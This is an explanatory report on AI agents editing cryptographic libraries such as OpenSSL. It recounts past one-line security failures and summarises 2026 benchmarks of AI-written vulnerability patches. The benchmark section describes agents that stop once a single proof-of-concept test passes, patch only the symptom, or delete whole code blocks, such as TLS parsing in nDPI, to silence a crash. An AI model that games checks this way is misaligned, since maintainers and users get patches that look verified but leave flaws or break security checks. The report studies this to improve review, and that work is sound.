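# Letting an AI agent modify cryptographic library code: the risks, the review and the case for small patches

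## What a cryptographic library does and how AI agents came to edit one

A cryptographic library is shared code that handles encryption, digital signatures, secret keys and secure connections for other programs. OpenSSL, which dates from 1998, is among the most widely used. Since 2025, some repairs to OpenSSL have come from AI agents, which are AI models that read a codebase, edit its files, run commands and tests, and return a finished change. One wrong line in a cryptographic library can disable a security check in every program that relies on the library, even though all the tests still pass. Anyone who maintains such a library, or a private copy of one, now has to decide whether to let an agent edit it and how to judge the agent's changes.

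### What the library contains

The lowest layer consists of ciphers, which are algorithms such as AES that scramble data under a secret key. Modern ciphers are usually used with an authentication tag, a short value computed from the key and the message. The receiver computes the tag again and rejects the message if the two tags differ. Digital signatures do a related job with a pair of keys. The owner signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. All of this depends on good random numbers, which keep attackers from guessing the keys.

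Unlike most software, code at this level must also keep its running time from revealing secrets. If signing takes slightly longer for some secret values than for others, an observer who times enough signatures may be able to work out the key. Cryptographers call this a timing leak, and they call code written to avoid it constant-time code.

Certificates, a layer higher, tie a public key to a name, such as a website's domain, and carry the signature of an authority that vouches for the link. The library first parses the certificate, turning bytes from an unverified sender into a structure the program can use. Certificate verification then checks that the other side of a connection is who it claims to be. The code follows a chain of signatures up to an authority that the computer already trusts, and checks dates, names and permitted uses along the way.

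The TLS protocol combines these parts to encrypt and authenticate most internet connections, including HTTPS. The two sides agree on algorithms, the server proves its identity with a certificate, and both sides derive fresh keys for the traffic. OpenSSL also implements QUIC, a newer transport protocol that includes TLS, as well as formats for signed and encrypted mail and a protocol for requesting certificates. OpenSSL's FIPS module is validated against the US government standard for cryptographic software, which makes changes to that module slower and more expensive.

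Few programmers write their own cryptographic code, so a mistake in one library can affect web servers, mail servers, database clients and the networking code of whole programming languages. On most Linux systems, many programs load a single shared copy of the library, and one update repairs them all. Programs that include their own copy stay vulnerable until their developers rebuild them. A flaw in old code can also affect many versions of a library. AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, reported that some of the flaws OpenSSL repaired in January 2026 dated back to 1998. In its advisory of 9 June 2026, OpenSSL (2026) described a memory error in the code that checks signed messages, which affected all seven versions still under support, from 1.0.2 to 4.0.

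### The path of a patch

A flaw that OpenSSL repaired in August 2026 shows how an edit reaches the public. Filipe Casal of the security firm Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, reported it on 25 June. The flaw was in the code that programs use to request certificates from a server. When a reply came from an unexpected sender, the library used the sender's name as the template for an error message. An attacker can choose that name, and some names could crash the program.

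A report like this often includes a proof-of-concept input, a sample that shows the vulnerability is real. An agent asked for a fix reads the report, finds the responsible code, edits it and runs the tests. It then returns a patch, a proposed change that reviewers see as a diff, the list of lines removed and added. The textbook repair for this type of error is a very short change that uses a fixed template and passes the name in as plain data.

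The author then submits the patch as a pull request, a request to add the change to the project's code. Ordinary pull requests are public. Security fixes usually stay private until release day, because an attacker could use the diff to find the flaw. Automated systems build the library on different platforms and run its tests, mainly to catch regressions, which are things the change broke. People read the diff and comment on it. A maintainer, someone with the authority to accept or refuse patches, may ask for changes, rewrite the patch or turn it down. If the maintainer accepts it, the project merges it into the main line of development and copies it to each older version that has the same flaw, where the surrounding code may be different.

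Casal's fix came out on 25 August, two months after the report. The *OpenSSL Security Advisory* posted that day by Tomas Mraz (2026) lists the fix in four new releases (4.0.2, 3.6.4, 3.5.8 and 3.4.7) and credits it to Casal "in collaboration with OpenAI". Two other parties had independently reported the same flaw, one in July and one in August, which shows that others can find a flaw while its fix awaits release. The advisory gives each flaw a CVE number, which identifies it in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and names who found it and who wrote the fix.

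Most users don't get OpenSSL directly from the project, so others still have to pass each release on to them. AlmaLinux, a Linux distribution, published its own update, *ALSA-2026:1472* (2026), one day after OpenSSL's January release, and a bad patch would spread just as fast.

### How much AI-written code OpenSSL has accepted

The largest claim comes from AISLE. Stanislav Fort, in *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months*, counts 20 CVEs that the company's system found across three OpenSSL releases up to April 2026, and 10 for which OpenSSL shipped the system's fixes. Fort works for AISLE, and the post advertises its product, but OpenSSL publishes its own "Found by" and "Fix developed by" lines, so anyone can check. The lines in OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.5* and OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* give these totals:

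| OpenSSL release | CVEs crediting AISLE staff as finders | Fixes crediting only AISLE staff | Fixes AISLE staff share with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 27 January 2026 | 12 | 4 | 1 |
| 7 April 2026 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 6 | 4 |

The headline numbers are accurate, though four of the ten fixes were joint work. In three of those, the co-author was an OpenSSL developer. The fourth fixed CVE-2026-28386, an out-of-bounds read in one of the AES routines. Fort writes that AISLE developed this fix and presents Anthropic's Alex Gaynor only as a second, later reporter, but OpenSSL also names Gaynor among the fix's developers.

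OpenSSL's credit lines don't show how anyone produced the code, because they name people and employers but not tools. For AISLE's fixes, the only account of that comes from the company. According to Fort, when a fix is credited to an AISLE researcher, the AI system generated it and the maintainers accepted it "as-is or with minor adaptation". That may well be true, but "minor" is vague, and AISLE itself thanked the maintainers for refining patches and called their knowledge of the codebase essential to robust fixes. The credit lines can also omit AI involvement. The August advisory mentions OpenAI's part in Casal's fix, but the entry for the same fix in OpenSSL's list names only Casal and Trail of Bits.

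OpenSSL has accepted more of these fixes since April. The June advisory credits one fix jointly to an AISLE researcher and an OpenSSL developer, and two more to Gaynor together with OpenSSL developers. OpenSSL notes that a Red Hat engineer developed another two, one of them with a colleague, from the recommendations of Gaynor, who had reported both flaws. Casal's August fix came next, followed in November by a second from Casal for a memory error in QUIC. That makes at least fifteen accepted fixes with a named author from AISLE, Anthropic or Trail of Bits, though the credits don't show how much of the code in Gaynor's fixes or Casal's November fix a model wrote.

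OpenSSL rated thirteen of the fifteen flaws Low and two Moderate. Its own developers fixed the High-severity flaws, including the stack overflow that AISLE had reported before the January release and the signature-checking error in the June advisory, which a researcher at the security firm Calif found with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. Even so, some of the code that agents changed was not trivial. A Low rating often means that few programs are exposed, and the fault itself can still be serious. One of Gaynor's June fixes repaired a typo that had put the wrong certificate into a chain, so that the library no longer really verified a replacement for a root certificate, the kind on which trust in all the others depends. The other added a missing comparison, without which a malicious peer could recover a private key. That flaw and the AES one were also in the FIPS module.

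### Why the demand for edits is rising

OpenSSL published 4 CVEs affecting version 3.5 between May and December 2025, and 65 between January and mid-November 2026. The longer second period explains little of this sixteenfold rise, and better searching explains much more. SecurityWeek's *OpenSSL Patches High-Severity Vulnerability Found With AI* described many of the 18 flaws in the June advisory as potentially AI discoveries. According to the credit lines, the reporters of 10 of the 18 include someone from Anthropic or AISLE, or the Calif researcher working with Claude. Staff of those firms share the credit for only 3 of the 18 fixes. Finding flaws has far outpaced fixing them, and the same small group of developers still does most of the fixing.

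Maintainers cannot let vulnerability reports pile up. In *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, Bruce Schneier (2026) expects both attackers and defenders to use AI to find flaws. He also quotes AISLE's statement that exploits for January's High-severity flaw appeared online quickly.

Several companies have responded by offering patches along with the reports. On 22 June 2026, OpenAI and Trail of Bits launched Patch the Planet, the largest such effort covered in this report. The motive, according to Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026), is that capable models will soon create a "firehose of bug reports" when open-source maintainers are already short of time. A Trail of Bits engineer spends a week on each selected project, and the work includes patches. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) names several participants that maintain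 cryptographic code: the Go project, RustCrypto and pyca, which maintains a cryptography package for Python.

The first sprint covered 19 projects, which had merged 37 patches by the launch, including new tests, build tooling and features as well as security fixes. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the same sprint found hundreds of security issues, many of them still under private disclosure. It also reports that the models produce many false positives, so Trail of Bits engineers checked every security issue by hand before passing it to the maintainers, who decide which patches to merge.

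Anthropic's counterpart, Project Glasswing, supports the security of open-source software. Fort, a competitor, calls it "genuinely positive for the ecosystem". Gaynor is named on 7 of the 18 reports in the June advisory, which gives some idea of how many reports Anthropic's staff now send to a single library, although OpenSSL does not record which ones came from Glasswing.

Libraries also have to change when the algorithms themselves turn out to be weak. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The two companies see no immediate threat to the public. But because the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, changing a library's code cannot fix them, and programs will have to stop using the affected algorithms. Both companies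 support the US government's call for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. The findings do not affect the US standards for post-quantum cryptography. The companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

For a library, this means larger edits than adding a missing length check. Developers have to add new algorithms, change how two computers agree on one, and retire old code without cutting off users who still need it. Mistakes in this work are easy to miss because the connection still succeeds. In March 2026, OpenSSL disclosed that servers with a certain common setting could choose an older key-exchange method even when both sides supported a post-quantum one. The list of algorithms may also change. In July, Anthropic's researchers used the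 model Claude Mythos Preview to find an attack that, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme. No production system was at risk, but a library that had adopted HAWK early would have had to remove it.

### The decisions, in order

The people responsible for a cryptographic library must first decide whether an agent should work on its code at all. That depends on what small mistakes have done to such libraries and how often AI-written security patches are correct. If they allow it, they must decide how much the agent may change. The cautious choice is an auditable patch, which has a single stated purpose and which a reviewer can check completely, including its effects on code it does not touch. Once the agent returns the patch, they choose who reviews it and what help those people get from AI reviewers, such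 as the one AISLE runs on OpenSSL's pull requests. They then test the patch, especially for inputs the library must refuse and secrets it must not leak, and for some code they decide whether to require a machine-checked proof as well. Finally, a maintainer accepts or refuses the patch, records the agent's part in it (OpenSSL has a policy on AI contributions) and gets any accepted change to users.

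## How a change of a few lines has broken cryptographic libraries

In April 2025 OpenSSL released version 3.5.0 with a mistake in one of its command-line tools. The tool can attach a list of uses to a certificate and mark each as trusted or rejected, so that someone can, for example, trust an authority to vouch for websites but not for signed messages. In 3.5.0 the option for rejecting a use marked it as trusted instead. OpenSSL attributes this to "a copy & paste error during minor refactoring". Refactoring means tidying code without intending to change what it does. The code for rejected uses is nearly identical to the code for trusted ones, and after the edit it referred to the trusted uses.

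This flaw, CVE-2025-4575, did little harm. It affected only people who keep certificates in OpenSSL's own trusted-certificate format and add rejected uses with this tool. OpenSSL rated it Low and fixed it in version 3.5.1, twelve weeks after 3.5.0. But it escaped notice in a way typical of much worse flaws. The command ran without an error and wrote a valid certificate. A reviewer skimming the diff would have seen two matching blocks of code, as expected. To catch the mistake, a test had to add a rejected use and then check that the certificate was rejected for that use, and OpenSSL evidently had no such test.

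Here the edit inverted a meaning. Other changes, to OpenSSL and other libraries, have skipped a check, removed the randomness from keys, replaced one information leak with another, left the program writing to memory it had already freed, or dropped a check while translating code from one language to another. People wrote the faulty code in nearly all of these cases. Five of the seven changes date from 2020 or earlier, before coding agents existed, and OpenSSL attributes the 2025 error to copying and pasting. It is unclear from the advisory whether a person or an agent wrote the remaining change, made to the library Botan in March 2026.

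### Debian's two lines

In April 2006 a user of Debian, a Linux distribution, reported that programs using OpenSSL set off warnings in Valgrind, a tool that detects memory errors. The warnings appeared because the library was reading memory that nothing had written to yet. Debian's maintainer for the OpenSSL package traced them to two lines in the random number generator and asked on an OpenSSL mailing list about removing those lines. An OpenSSL developer supported removing them if it helped with debugging. Debian disabled both lines in its own copy, a change OpenSSL itself never made, and shipped the result that September.

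The two lines contained the same function call, which mixed the contents of a buffer into the generator's pool, the internal state from which it computes its output. But the lines were in different functions. One mixed in whatever was already in the buffer that a program had supplied for its random bytes. That call did cause warnings, and removing it was close to harmless. OpenSSL's source had a switch to leave it out when using a tool of this kind. The other call was in the function that receives all the seed material, the unpredictable data that makes each run of the generator different. With that call gone, the only thing that still varied was the process ID, a number that Linux gives each running program and that normally went no higher than 32,768.

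For any given type and size of key, a Debian machine of a given architecture could therefore produce only about 32,000 different keys, and an attacker could compute them all in advance. The keys encrypted, signed and logged people in as usual, so their owners saw nothing wrong. Statistical tests of the generator's output would not have revealed the flaw either, because the generator still hashed its state, and hashes look random even when the input is a small number. Two people would have noticed a problem only if they had happened to compare identical keys.

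The flaw lasted about 20 months, until Luciano Bello, a Debian developer, discovered it and Debian announced it in May 2008. Updating the package only prevented new weak keys, so administrators had to find and replace every SSH key and certificate that an affected machine had generated, on Debian, Ubuntu and any other system where people had copied them. They also had to replace DSA keys generated on unaffected machines if anyone had used them to sign on an affected one, because a DSA signature made with predictable random numbers reveals the private key.

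Scott Yilek, Eric Rescorla, Hovav Shacham and colleagues (2009), in *When Private Keys Are Public*, measured how slowly servers replaced their weak keys. They scanned more than 50,000 web servers every day, starting four days after the announcement, and found 751 with weak keys. Almost six months later, 30% of those servers were still using them. Meanwhile, certificate authorities kept issuing new certificates for weak keys. In 2024, the journalist Hanno Böck still found hundreds of keys from the Debian flaw among those that internet domains publish to authenticate their email.

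### Checks that never ran

Apple's flaw of 2014 is the best-known one-line mistake in this field. It was in Secure Transport, the TLS library of iOS and OS X, in the function that checks a server's signature during the opening exchange of a connection. The function goes through a series of steps. After each one it jumps to a label called `fail` if something has gone wrong. One of the jumps appeared twice:

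```
if ((err = SSLHashSHA1.update(&hashCtx, &signedParams)) != 0)
    goto fail;
    goto fail;
```

In C, an `if` without braces governs only the next statement, so the second jump ran every time despite its indentation. It skipped the step that verifies the signature. The code at `fail` cleans up and returns the variable `err`, which still held zero from the last successful step, and zero means success.

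Apple's library no longer verified that a server held the private key for its certificate. It still checked the certificate's name, dates and chain of signatures. But certificates are public, so anyone who could intercept a connection could present a website's real certificate without having the private key, and the device would treat the attacker's server as the real site.

Every genuine server sent a valid signature, so skipping the check changed nothing that a user or an ordinary test could see. Adam Langley, a Google engineer, explained in *Apple's SSL/TLS bug* (2014) that a test for this mistake is awkward to write, because it needs a TLS server that behaves correctly until late in the exchange and then sends a bad signature. Compilers can warn about code that can never run, but Apple's compiler did not include that warning in its usual set. Apple has never said publicly how the line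 got there. A common and plausible guess is that someone botched a merge of two versions of the file.

The flaw was in iOS from version 6, released in September 2012, until February 2014, when Apple patched iPhones four days before Macs. Researchers worked out the flaw from the iPhone update within about a day, which left Mac users with a publicly known vulnerability and no patch.

In 2026, a reasonable-looking line of code caused Botan, a C++ cryptographic library, to skip one of its own checks. Botan's verification code normally follows the chain from a server's certificate up to a trusted root certificate. Version 3.11.0 extended this code so that the chain could end at the server's certificate if that certificate was itself trusted. The new code checked for this by calling an existing function, `certificate_known`.

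That function returned true if the trusted store contained any certificate with the same name and, where there was one, the same key identifier, even if the certificate being checked was not there. Whoever creates a certificate can choose both fields. The advisory text in MITRE's *Botan has a certificate authentication bypass due to trust anchor confusion* (2026) calls the function's name misleading and says that the extension relied on an exact match. A forged certificate that matched a trusted root in those two fields therefore passed as a root. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-2FETJP49 · randombit/botan*, which reports how Claude found the flaw, the later checks then compared the forged certificate with itself, and all succeeded.

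The function was far less dangerous before 3.11.0, when no code in path validation depended on it for an exact match. A reviewer reading only the new lines would have seen a call to `certificate_known` where the code had to check whether a certificate was known. Even a negative test, which passes only if the library rejects a bad input, could have missed the problem. When Anthropic tried a forged certificate with an unrelated name, Botan correctly rejected it. The test had to use a forgery with a matching name, and mainly someone who already doubted the function would think to try that.

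The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity. Botan released the vulnerable version, 3.11.0, on 15 March and the corrected 3.11.1 on 31 March, four days after Anthropic reported the flaw. Anthropic proposed a one-line fix that compared the certificate found in the store with the one the server had sent. Probably few users had the vulnerable version. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-34580*, the vulnerable code never reached even the distribution's development branch. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no exploitation by the day after the CVE was published.

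### A check lost in translation

The Java case began with a large change. Until 2020, Java's standard library used C and C++ code to check signatures made with ECDSA, a widely used elliptic-curve algorithm. For Java 15, the developers rewrote that code in Java but left out its first step, which tested whether the two numbers in the signature were in the permitted range.

An ECDSA signature consists of two whole numbers, *r* and *s*. The standard requires both to lie between 1 and *n* − 1, where *n* is a fixed large prime belonging to the curve. To check a signature on a message with hash *z*, the verifier computes

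*u*₁ = *z* · *s*⁻¹ mod *n* and *u*₂ = *r* · *s*⁻¹ mod *n*,

and then the point *R* = *u*₁*G* + *u*₂*Q*. Here *G* is a fixed point on the curve and *Q* is the signer's public key. The signature is valid if the horizontal coordinate of *R* equals *r*, modulo *n*.

The rest of the calculation depends on the range test, because *s*⁻¹ does not exist when *s* is 0. Java computed the inverse by raising *s* to the power *n* − 2, a standard shortcut that works for every permitted value and gives 0 for 0. Both *u*₁ and *u*₂ then become 0, so *R* becomes the curve's "point at infinity", which the Java code represented with a coordinate of 0. If *r* is also 0, the two sides match, so Java accepted a signature made of two zeros for any message and any public key.

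Neil Madden found the flaw while working at the security company ForgeRock and described it in *Psychic Signatures in Java* (2022). Java programs use ECDSA to check login tokens, website certificates and other data, so an attacker could forge any of these on affected versions. Oracle, which maintains Java, scored the flaw 7.5 out of 10, and ForgeRock scored it 10. Released versions of Java contained the flaw for 19 months, from September 2020 to April 2022, including five months after Madden reported it.

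Honest signers never produce a signature of zeros, so the code correctly accepted every real signature. It also rejected signatures with ordinary mistakes, so a test that altered one character of a message would have passed. Google had already published Project Wycheproof, a collection of tests that included signatures with out-of-range values, but those tests help only if developers run them. The omission was also hard to catch in review, as it was only a line or two in a large and otherwise correct rewrite. Reviewers can check each line of new code as they read it, but to notice that a line is missing they have to compare the code with the standard or with the version it replaces.

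### Security fixes that opened new flaws

In February 2013 Nadhem AlFardan and Kenneth Paterson published Lucky Thirteen, a timing attack on TLS. It targeted ciphers in CBC mode, in which the sender pads each message to a whole number of blocks. An attacker who alters an encrypted message and can tell whether the receiver found the padding correct can recover the contents by repeating this many times. TLS libraries returned the same error either way, but took very slightly longer in some cases than in others.

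To fix the Lucky Thirteen timing attack, OpenSSL rewrote its padding check as constant-time code. The new version always read the same bytes and compared each one with either the expected padding or the authentication tag, but it no longer checked that the message was long enough to contain both. A server therefore answered certain malformed messages with a different error from the rest, and an attacker could use that error to learn the information that had previously leaked through timing. OpenSSL's advisory of May 2016 rated the new flaw, CVE-2016-2107, High and traced it to the Lucky Thirteen fix. The repair added one comparison to each of two files.

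The flaw was only in the code that OpenSSL uses on processors with built-in AES instructions. In 2013, another bug in that code caused the first release with the Lucky Thirteen fix to break valid connections on those processors. Users noticed at once, and OpenSSL published a corrected version six days later. The missing length check stayed for more than three years. Normal programs never send a message too short to hold its own tag, so nobody noticed the flaw until Juraj Somorovsky, a researcher at Ruhr University Bochum, tried such messages with TLS-Attacker, a tool he had built to send malformed TLS traffic.

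A second security fix went wrong much faster and more seriously. On 22 September 2016 OpenSSL released version 1.1.0a, which fixed a Low-severity flaw in how it handled incoming messages. The library had set aside memory for a message before checking that its announced length was acceptable, so a peer could make it waste memory. The patch changed when the library enlarges its message buffer.

OpenSSL's buffer for an incoming message starts at 16 kilobytes. When a program enlarges a block of memory, the system may move the block and free the old location. OpenSSL kept a second pointer to the message, and after the patch nothing updated that pointer when the buffer moved. If a message larger than 16 kilobytes arrived, the library wrote part of it into freed memory. The likely result was a crash, but an attacker might also have been able to run their own code. OpenSSL rated the new flaw, CVE-2016-6309,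 Critical, its highest level.

Most messages in the opening exchange of a TLS connection are far smaller than 16 kilobytes, so ordinary connections worked. Robert Święcki of Google found the flaw one day after the release with a fuzzer, a program that generates huge numbers of unusual inputs and checks for crashes. OpenSSL released a fix on 26 September. Probably few programs were exposed, because the fix came within four days and the 1.1.0 series was only a month old.

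That day OpenSSL also had to repair version 1.0.2i, another of the 22 September releases. When the developers brought a bug fix from the newer 1.1.0 series to the older one, they left out a safety check. As a result, programs crashed when they tried to read a certificate revocation list, which names certificates that an authority has cancelled. The mistake was easy to find because it broke a legitimate use of the library.

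### Why nobody noticed

Legitimate users are good at finding bugs that get in their way, but in all seven cases the library kept working for them. It failed only where it should have rejected an input, kept a secret unpredictable or handled something unusual. Most tests also check legitimate use, such as whether the library accepts a valid certificate or can decrypt a message it has encrypted. A security property usually concerns inputs that only an attacker would send, so a library can lose that property and still pass many such tests.

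| Change | Type of failure | What a reviewer had to notice or know | Time in released versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debian's edit to the random number generator | Randomness lost | One of two identical calls carried all the seed material | 20 months |
| Apple's second `goto fail` | Check skipped | The extra line always ran, and the function then reported success | 17 months |
| OpenSSL's fix for Lucky Thirteen | Timing leak replaced by a leak through error messages | A message could be too short to hold both tag and padding | 39 months |
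| OpenSSL's memory fix in 1.1.0a | Memory freed too early | A second pointer still held the buffer's old address | 4 days |
| Java's rewrite of ECDSA checking | Check lost in translation | The old code and the standard both refused zeros | 19 months |
| OpenSSL's refactoring in 3.5.0 | Meaning inverted | The code for rejected uses pointed to trusted ones | 12 weeks |
| Botan's extension of certificate verification | Check skipped | `certificate_known` did not compare whole certificates | 16 days |

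Two of these mistakes, Apple's duplicated jump and OpenSSL's pasted code, were visible in the changed lines, and a careful reader could have caught either without opening another file. The other five depended on something outside those lines: what a function really does, which other variable points to the same memory, what the previous version refused, or how the server replies to an input the patch doesn't mention. A diff normally shows only a few lines around each change and doesn't mark the relevant code elsewhere. Debian's maintainer did ask the people who knew the generator, but asked about a Valgrind warning and got an answer about debugging.

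How long each flaw lasted seems to have depended largely on how soon someone looked for it. A fuzzer took one day to find the memory error in 1.1.0a, and Claude found Botan's flaw within two weeks of the release. A single malformed message could reveal the error in the Lucky Thirteen fix, but that error lasted longest because for three years nobody reported sending one. Severity and size are much poorer predictors of how long a flaw lasts. The Critical flaw lasted four days and the High one more than three years, though each involved only a line or two.

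These cases were selected because they are failures, so they don't show how often a small change breaks something. OpenSSL's developers make small edits all the time, and the great majority do no harm. Old code that nobody touches can also be dangerous. In September 2026 OpenSSL fixed a High-severity flaw that could send parts of a program's memory to the other side unencrypted. The flaw was in DTLS, the version of TLS for connections that may lose data. The Hacker News' *OpenSSL Fixes High-Severity DTLS Flaw That Can Leak Heap Memory Unencrypted* (2026) does not trace it to any earlier fix. The flaw affected every branch back to 1.0.2, which first came out in 2015, and refusing all edits would have left it in place.

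The cases show that the size of a patch is a poor guide to its risk, even though a small patch is easier to read. The clearest evidence is Debian's diff, which removed the same call in two places. One removal made almost no difference, but the other made every new key guessable. Someone who counted the lines, or even compared their text, would have judged the two removals equally safe.

These patches also came from ordinary requests to silence a warning, tidy some code, move a component to another language or close a reported vulnerability. Developers now give the same jobs to AI agents. An agent can read far more of the surrounding code than most reviewers have time for, which might have helped in the Botan case or with the second pointer in 1.1.0a. But agents also tend to rely on the test suite to judge when a job is finished, and all seven of these changes passed the tests their developers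 had.

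## How often AI-written security patches are correct, and how they fail

In 2026 several research groups measured how well AI agents repair known vulnerabilities. The agents' success rates ranged from 26% to 97%, depending largely on how strictly the researchers checked the patches and how hard the vulnerabilities were. The highest rates come from checks that only replay the input from the vulnerability report. The rates fall sharply when a patch must also block related inputs and preserve the program's normal behaviour.

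None of these studies measured patches to a mature cryptographic library such as OpenSSL, but they show what a wrong patch tends to look like when it comes with a passing test.

### Symptom fixes and root-cause fixes

A program often crashes in one part of its code because another part produced a bad value earlier. A root-cause fix corrects the mistake that produced the value. A symptom fix adds a check where the program crashes, which prevents the reported input from crashing it but leaves the original mistake in place.

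*PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in mruby, a small implementation of Ruby that compiles scripts and runs them on a virtual machine. When a function call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler must pack them into an array, because the virtual machine expects one. In one kind of assignment, the compiler used the wrong limit and left 15 arguments unpacked. The virtual machine then treated an ordinary value as an array and read memory it should not have.

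Mruby's developers corrected the limit in the compiler. An AI agent given the same bug instead added a check in the virtual machine that the value was an array. This stopped the reported crash, but the agent guarded only one of the virtual machine routines that read their arguments this way. The patch also failed when the first argument was itself an array. The check then passed, the virtual machine treated that array as the whole argument list, and the script ran to the end but gave a wrong answer.

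Neil Madden reported that Java's signature code accepted a signature of two zeros. Rejecting only that signature would have fixed the symptom, but fixing the root cause meant restoring the missing range test.

### Why a score of 97% overstated repair ability

SEC-bench is a set of 300 repair tasks taken from real C and C++ projects. Shen and colleagues found that OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3% of them. But a patch passes if a single proof-of-concept input no longer triggers the error, so a patch that fixes only the symptom can pass as easily as one that fixes the root cause.

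The locations of the agents' edits suggest that many patches fixed only the symptom. Codex changed a function on the crash stack, the list of functions active at the moment of the crash, in 81% of its patches. In 92 of the tasks, the developers had fixed the bug outside the crash stack, but 64% of Codex's patches for those tasks still changed a function on it.

Memorisation may also have raised the scores. The vulnerabilities in SEC-bench and the developers' fixes are public, so a model may have seen both in training. Using a measure of patch similarity they built, Shen and colleagues found that, on average, 25% of the patches from three agents closely matched the historical fix. When the same models worked without an agent's access to the whole codebase, the share was 11%. Shen and colleagues suggest that an agent supplies more of the surrounding code, which may help the model recall what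 it has seen. A close match doesn't prove memorisation, since some bugs have one obvious repair, but 25% is high enough to take the possibility seriously.

Shen and colleagues then built a harder benchmark, PatchBench, with 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects. They chose vulnerabilities that developers had fixed in code outside the crash stack. They moved each one into a newer version of its project, renamed variables and rearranged nearby code so that a remembered patch would no longer fit. They also checked every developer fix by hand and discarded tasks where the fix missed the root cause. On these tasks, the share of patches that closely matched the known fix fell to between 0% and 1.4%.

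PatchBench's checks are much stricter than SEC-bench's. A fuzzer generates variations on the proof-of-concept input, typically a few dozen for each vulnerability, and the patched program has to handle all of them without a memory error. On harmless inputs it must produce the same output as a correctly patched version. It must also pass the project's own unit tests. The results for five of the eleven agents were:

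| Agent and model | Stopped the original input | Stopped related inputs too | Kept normal behaviour | Passed everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 70.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |

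Whether a patch stops the original input is a poor guide even for choosing between agents. GPT-5's patches stopped it far more often than Gemini 3.5 Flash's did, yet GPT-5 solved slightly fewer tasks. Of the 213 tasks, 67 were not solved by any agent.

The agents' prompt included two instructions to fix the root cause. But their only test command replayed the original input, and many of them stopped once that test passed. Codex produced 81 patches that passed this test but failed a stricter one. In 41 of them, it added an incomplete check near the crash. One such patch, to the chemistry library RDKit, enlarged a buffer just before it overflowed, but other inputs could still carry the same bad values into other arrays.

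Other patches prevented the memory error but damaged the program. In assimp, a library that imports 3D models, Claude Code rewrote a loop to prevent an overflow, but the new loop changed the number of faces in the finished model. Buttercup, an agent that Trail of Bits built for a US government competition, repaired an overflow in the network analysis library nDPI by deleting the entire block of code that extracts information from TLS connections. Less often, an agent added a check so broad that the program refused valid inputs.

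Deleting code that crashes is especially worrying in a cryptographic library because that code may be part of a security check. If an agent removed a signature check because the check sometimes read past the end of a buffer, a tool that tests only for memory errors would not flag the patch. PatchBench also compares outputs, so it could catch this patch, but only if one of the test inputs had a bad signature.

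PatchBench probably understates how well agents do on an average bug, because it deliberately uses cases in which the crash report points to the wrong place. But the 59.2% also includes some incomplete fixes. Shen and colleagues reviewed Codex's successful patches by hand and found that 7.1% left part of the root cause unfixed, which would bring the rate down to about 55%. The strictest check also needs a correct version of the program for comparison, which someone judging a new patch doesn't have.

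*P2Patch* (2026), a study of a repair system that attacks its own patches, similarly reports that in 41% of runs, the system's patch blocked the input it was built against, but the researchers later found another input that reached the same vulnerability. They confirmed each bypass by running it.

### What the maintainers' own tests caught

When developers fix a bug, they often add a test for the behaviour they want. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, used such tests to judge agents' patches. They collected 112 past bugs from 84 projects in C, C++, Go and Rust, hid the developers' fixes and tests, and asked agents to repair the bugs. Each patch then had to stop the crash and pass both the project's older tests and the hidden ones.

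One of the bugs was in PHP's `range` function, which crashed when a program passed it a number and an empty list. A patch that rejects any unusual mixture of types would stop the crash and pass all of PHP's older tests, but it would also break programs that pass a number and a numeral in quotation marks, which PHP allows. The developers' new test checks that this mixture still works.

The researchers ran three generations of Anthropic's models on all 112 bugs:

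| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed the older tests | Passed the maintainers' new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

Opus 4.7 stopped the crash in 101 cases, but 33 of those patches failed the maintainers' tests. The older tests were almost no help in telling good patches from bad ones. A cryptographic library may have a far better test suite than most of these projects, but the seven flawed changes described earlier all passed the tests their developers had.

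A patch can fail a maintainer's test and still be secure. It may block every attack but return a different error from the one the maintainer chose, and some tests may be too narrow. So 60.7% probably underestimates how often Opus 4.7 closed the vulnerability, and is closer to how often it wrote a patch that the project could use unchanged.

Le and colleagues also tested giving an agent extra information, which mostly helped it stop the crash and did much less to make the patch acceptable. In C and C++, instructions for building and testing the project raised the share of crashes that Sonnet 4.0 stopped from 72% to 92%, or from 18 to 23 of 25 bugs. The share that passed the maintainers' tests rose only from 28% to 36%, a difference of two bugs. In Go, a readable program that triggered the bug raised the share of crashes stopped from 69.4% to 95.2%, but the share that passed the maintainers'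 tests rose only from 41.9% to 48.4%.

These results come from single runs on small groups of bugs, so a difference of a few points means little. The collection includes a few small cryptographic projects, such as the Go library gnark-crypto, but no library of OpenSSL's size or age. Le and colleagues report results by language and give no separate rate for the cryptographic code.

### FLAWED: six difficult vulnerabilities

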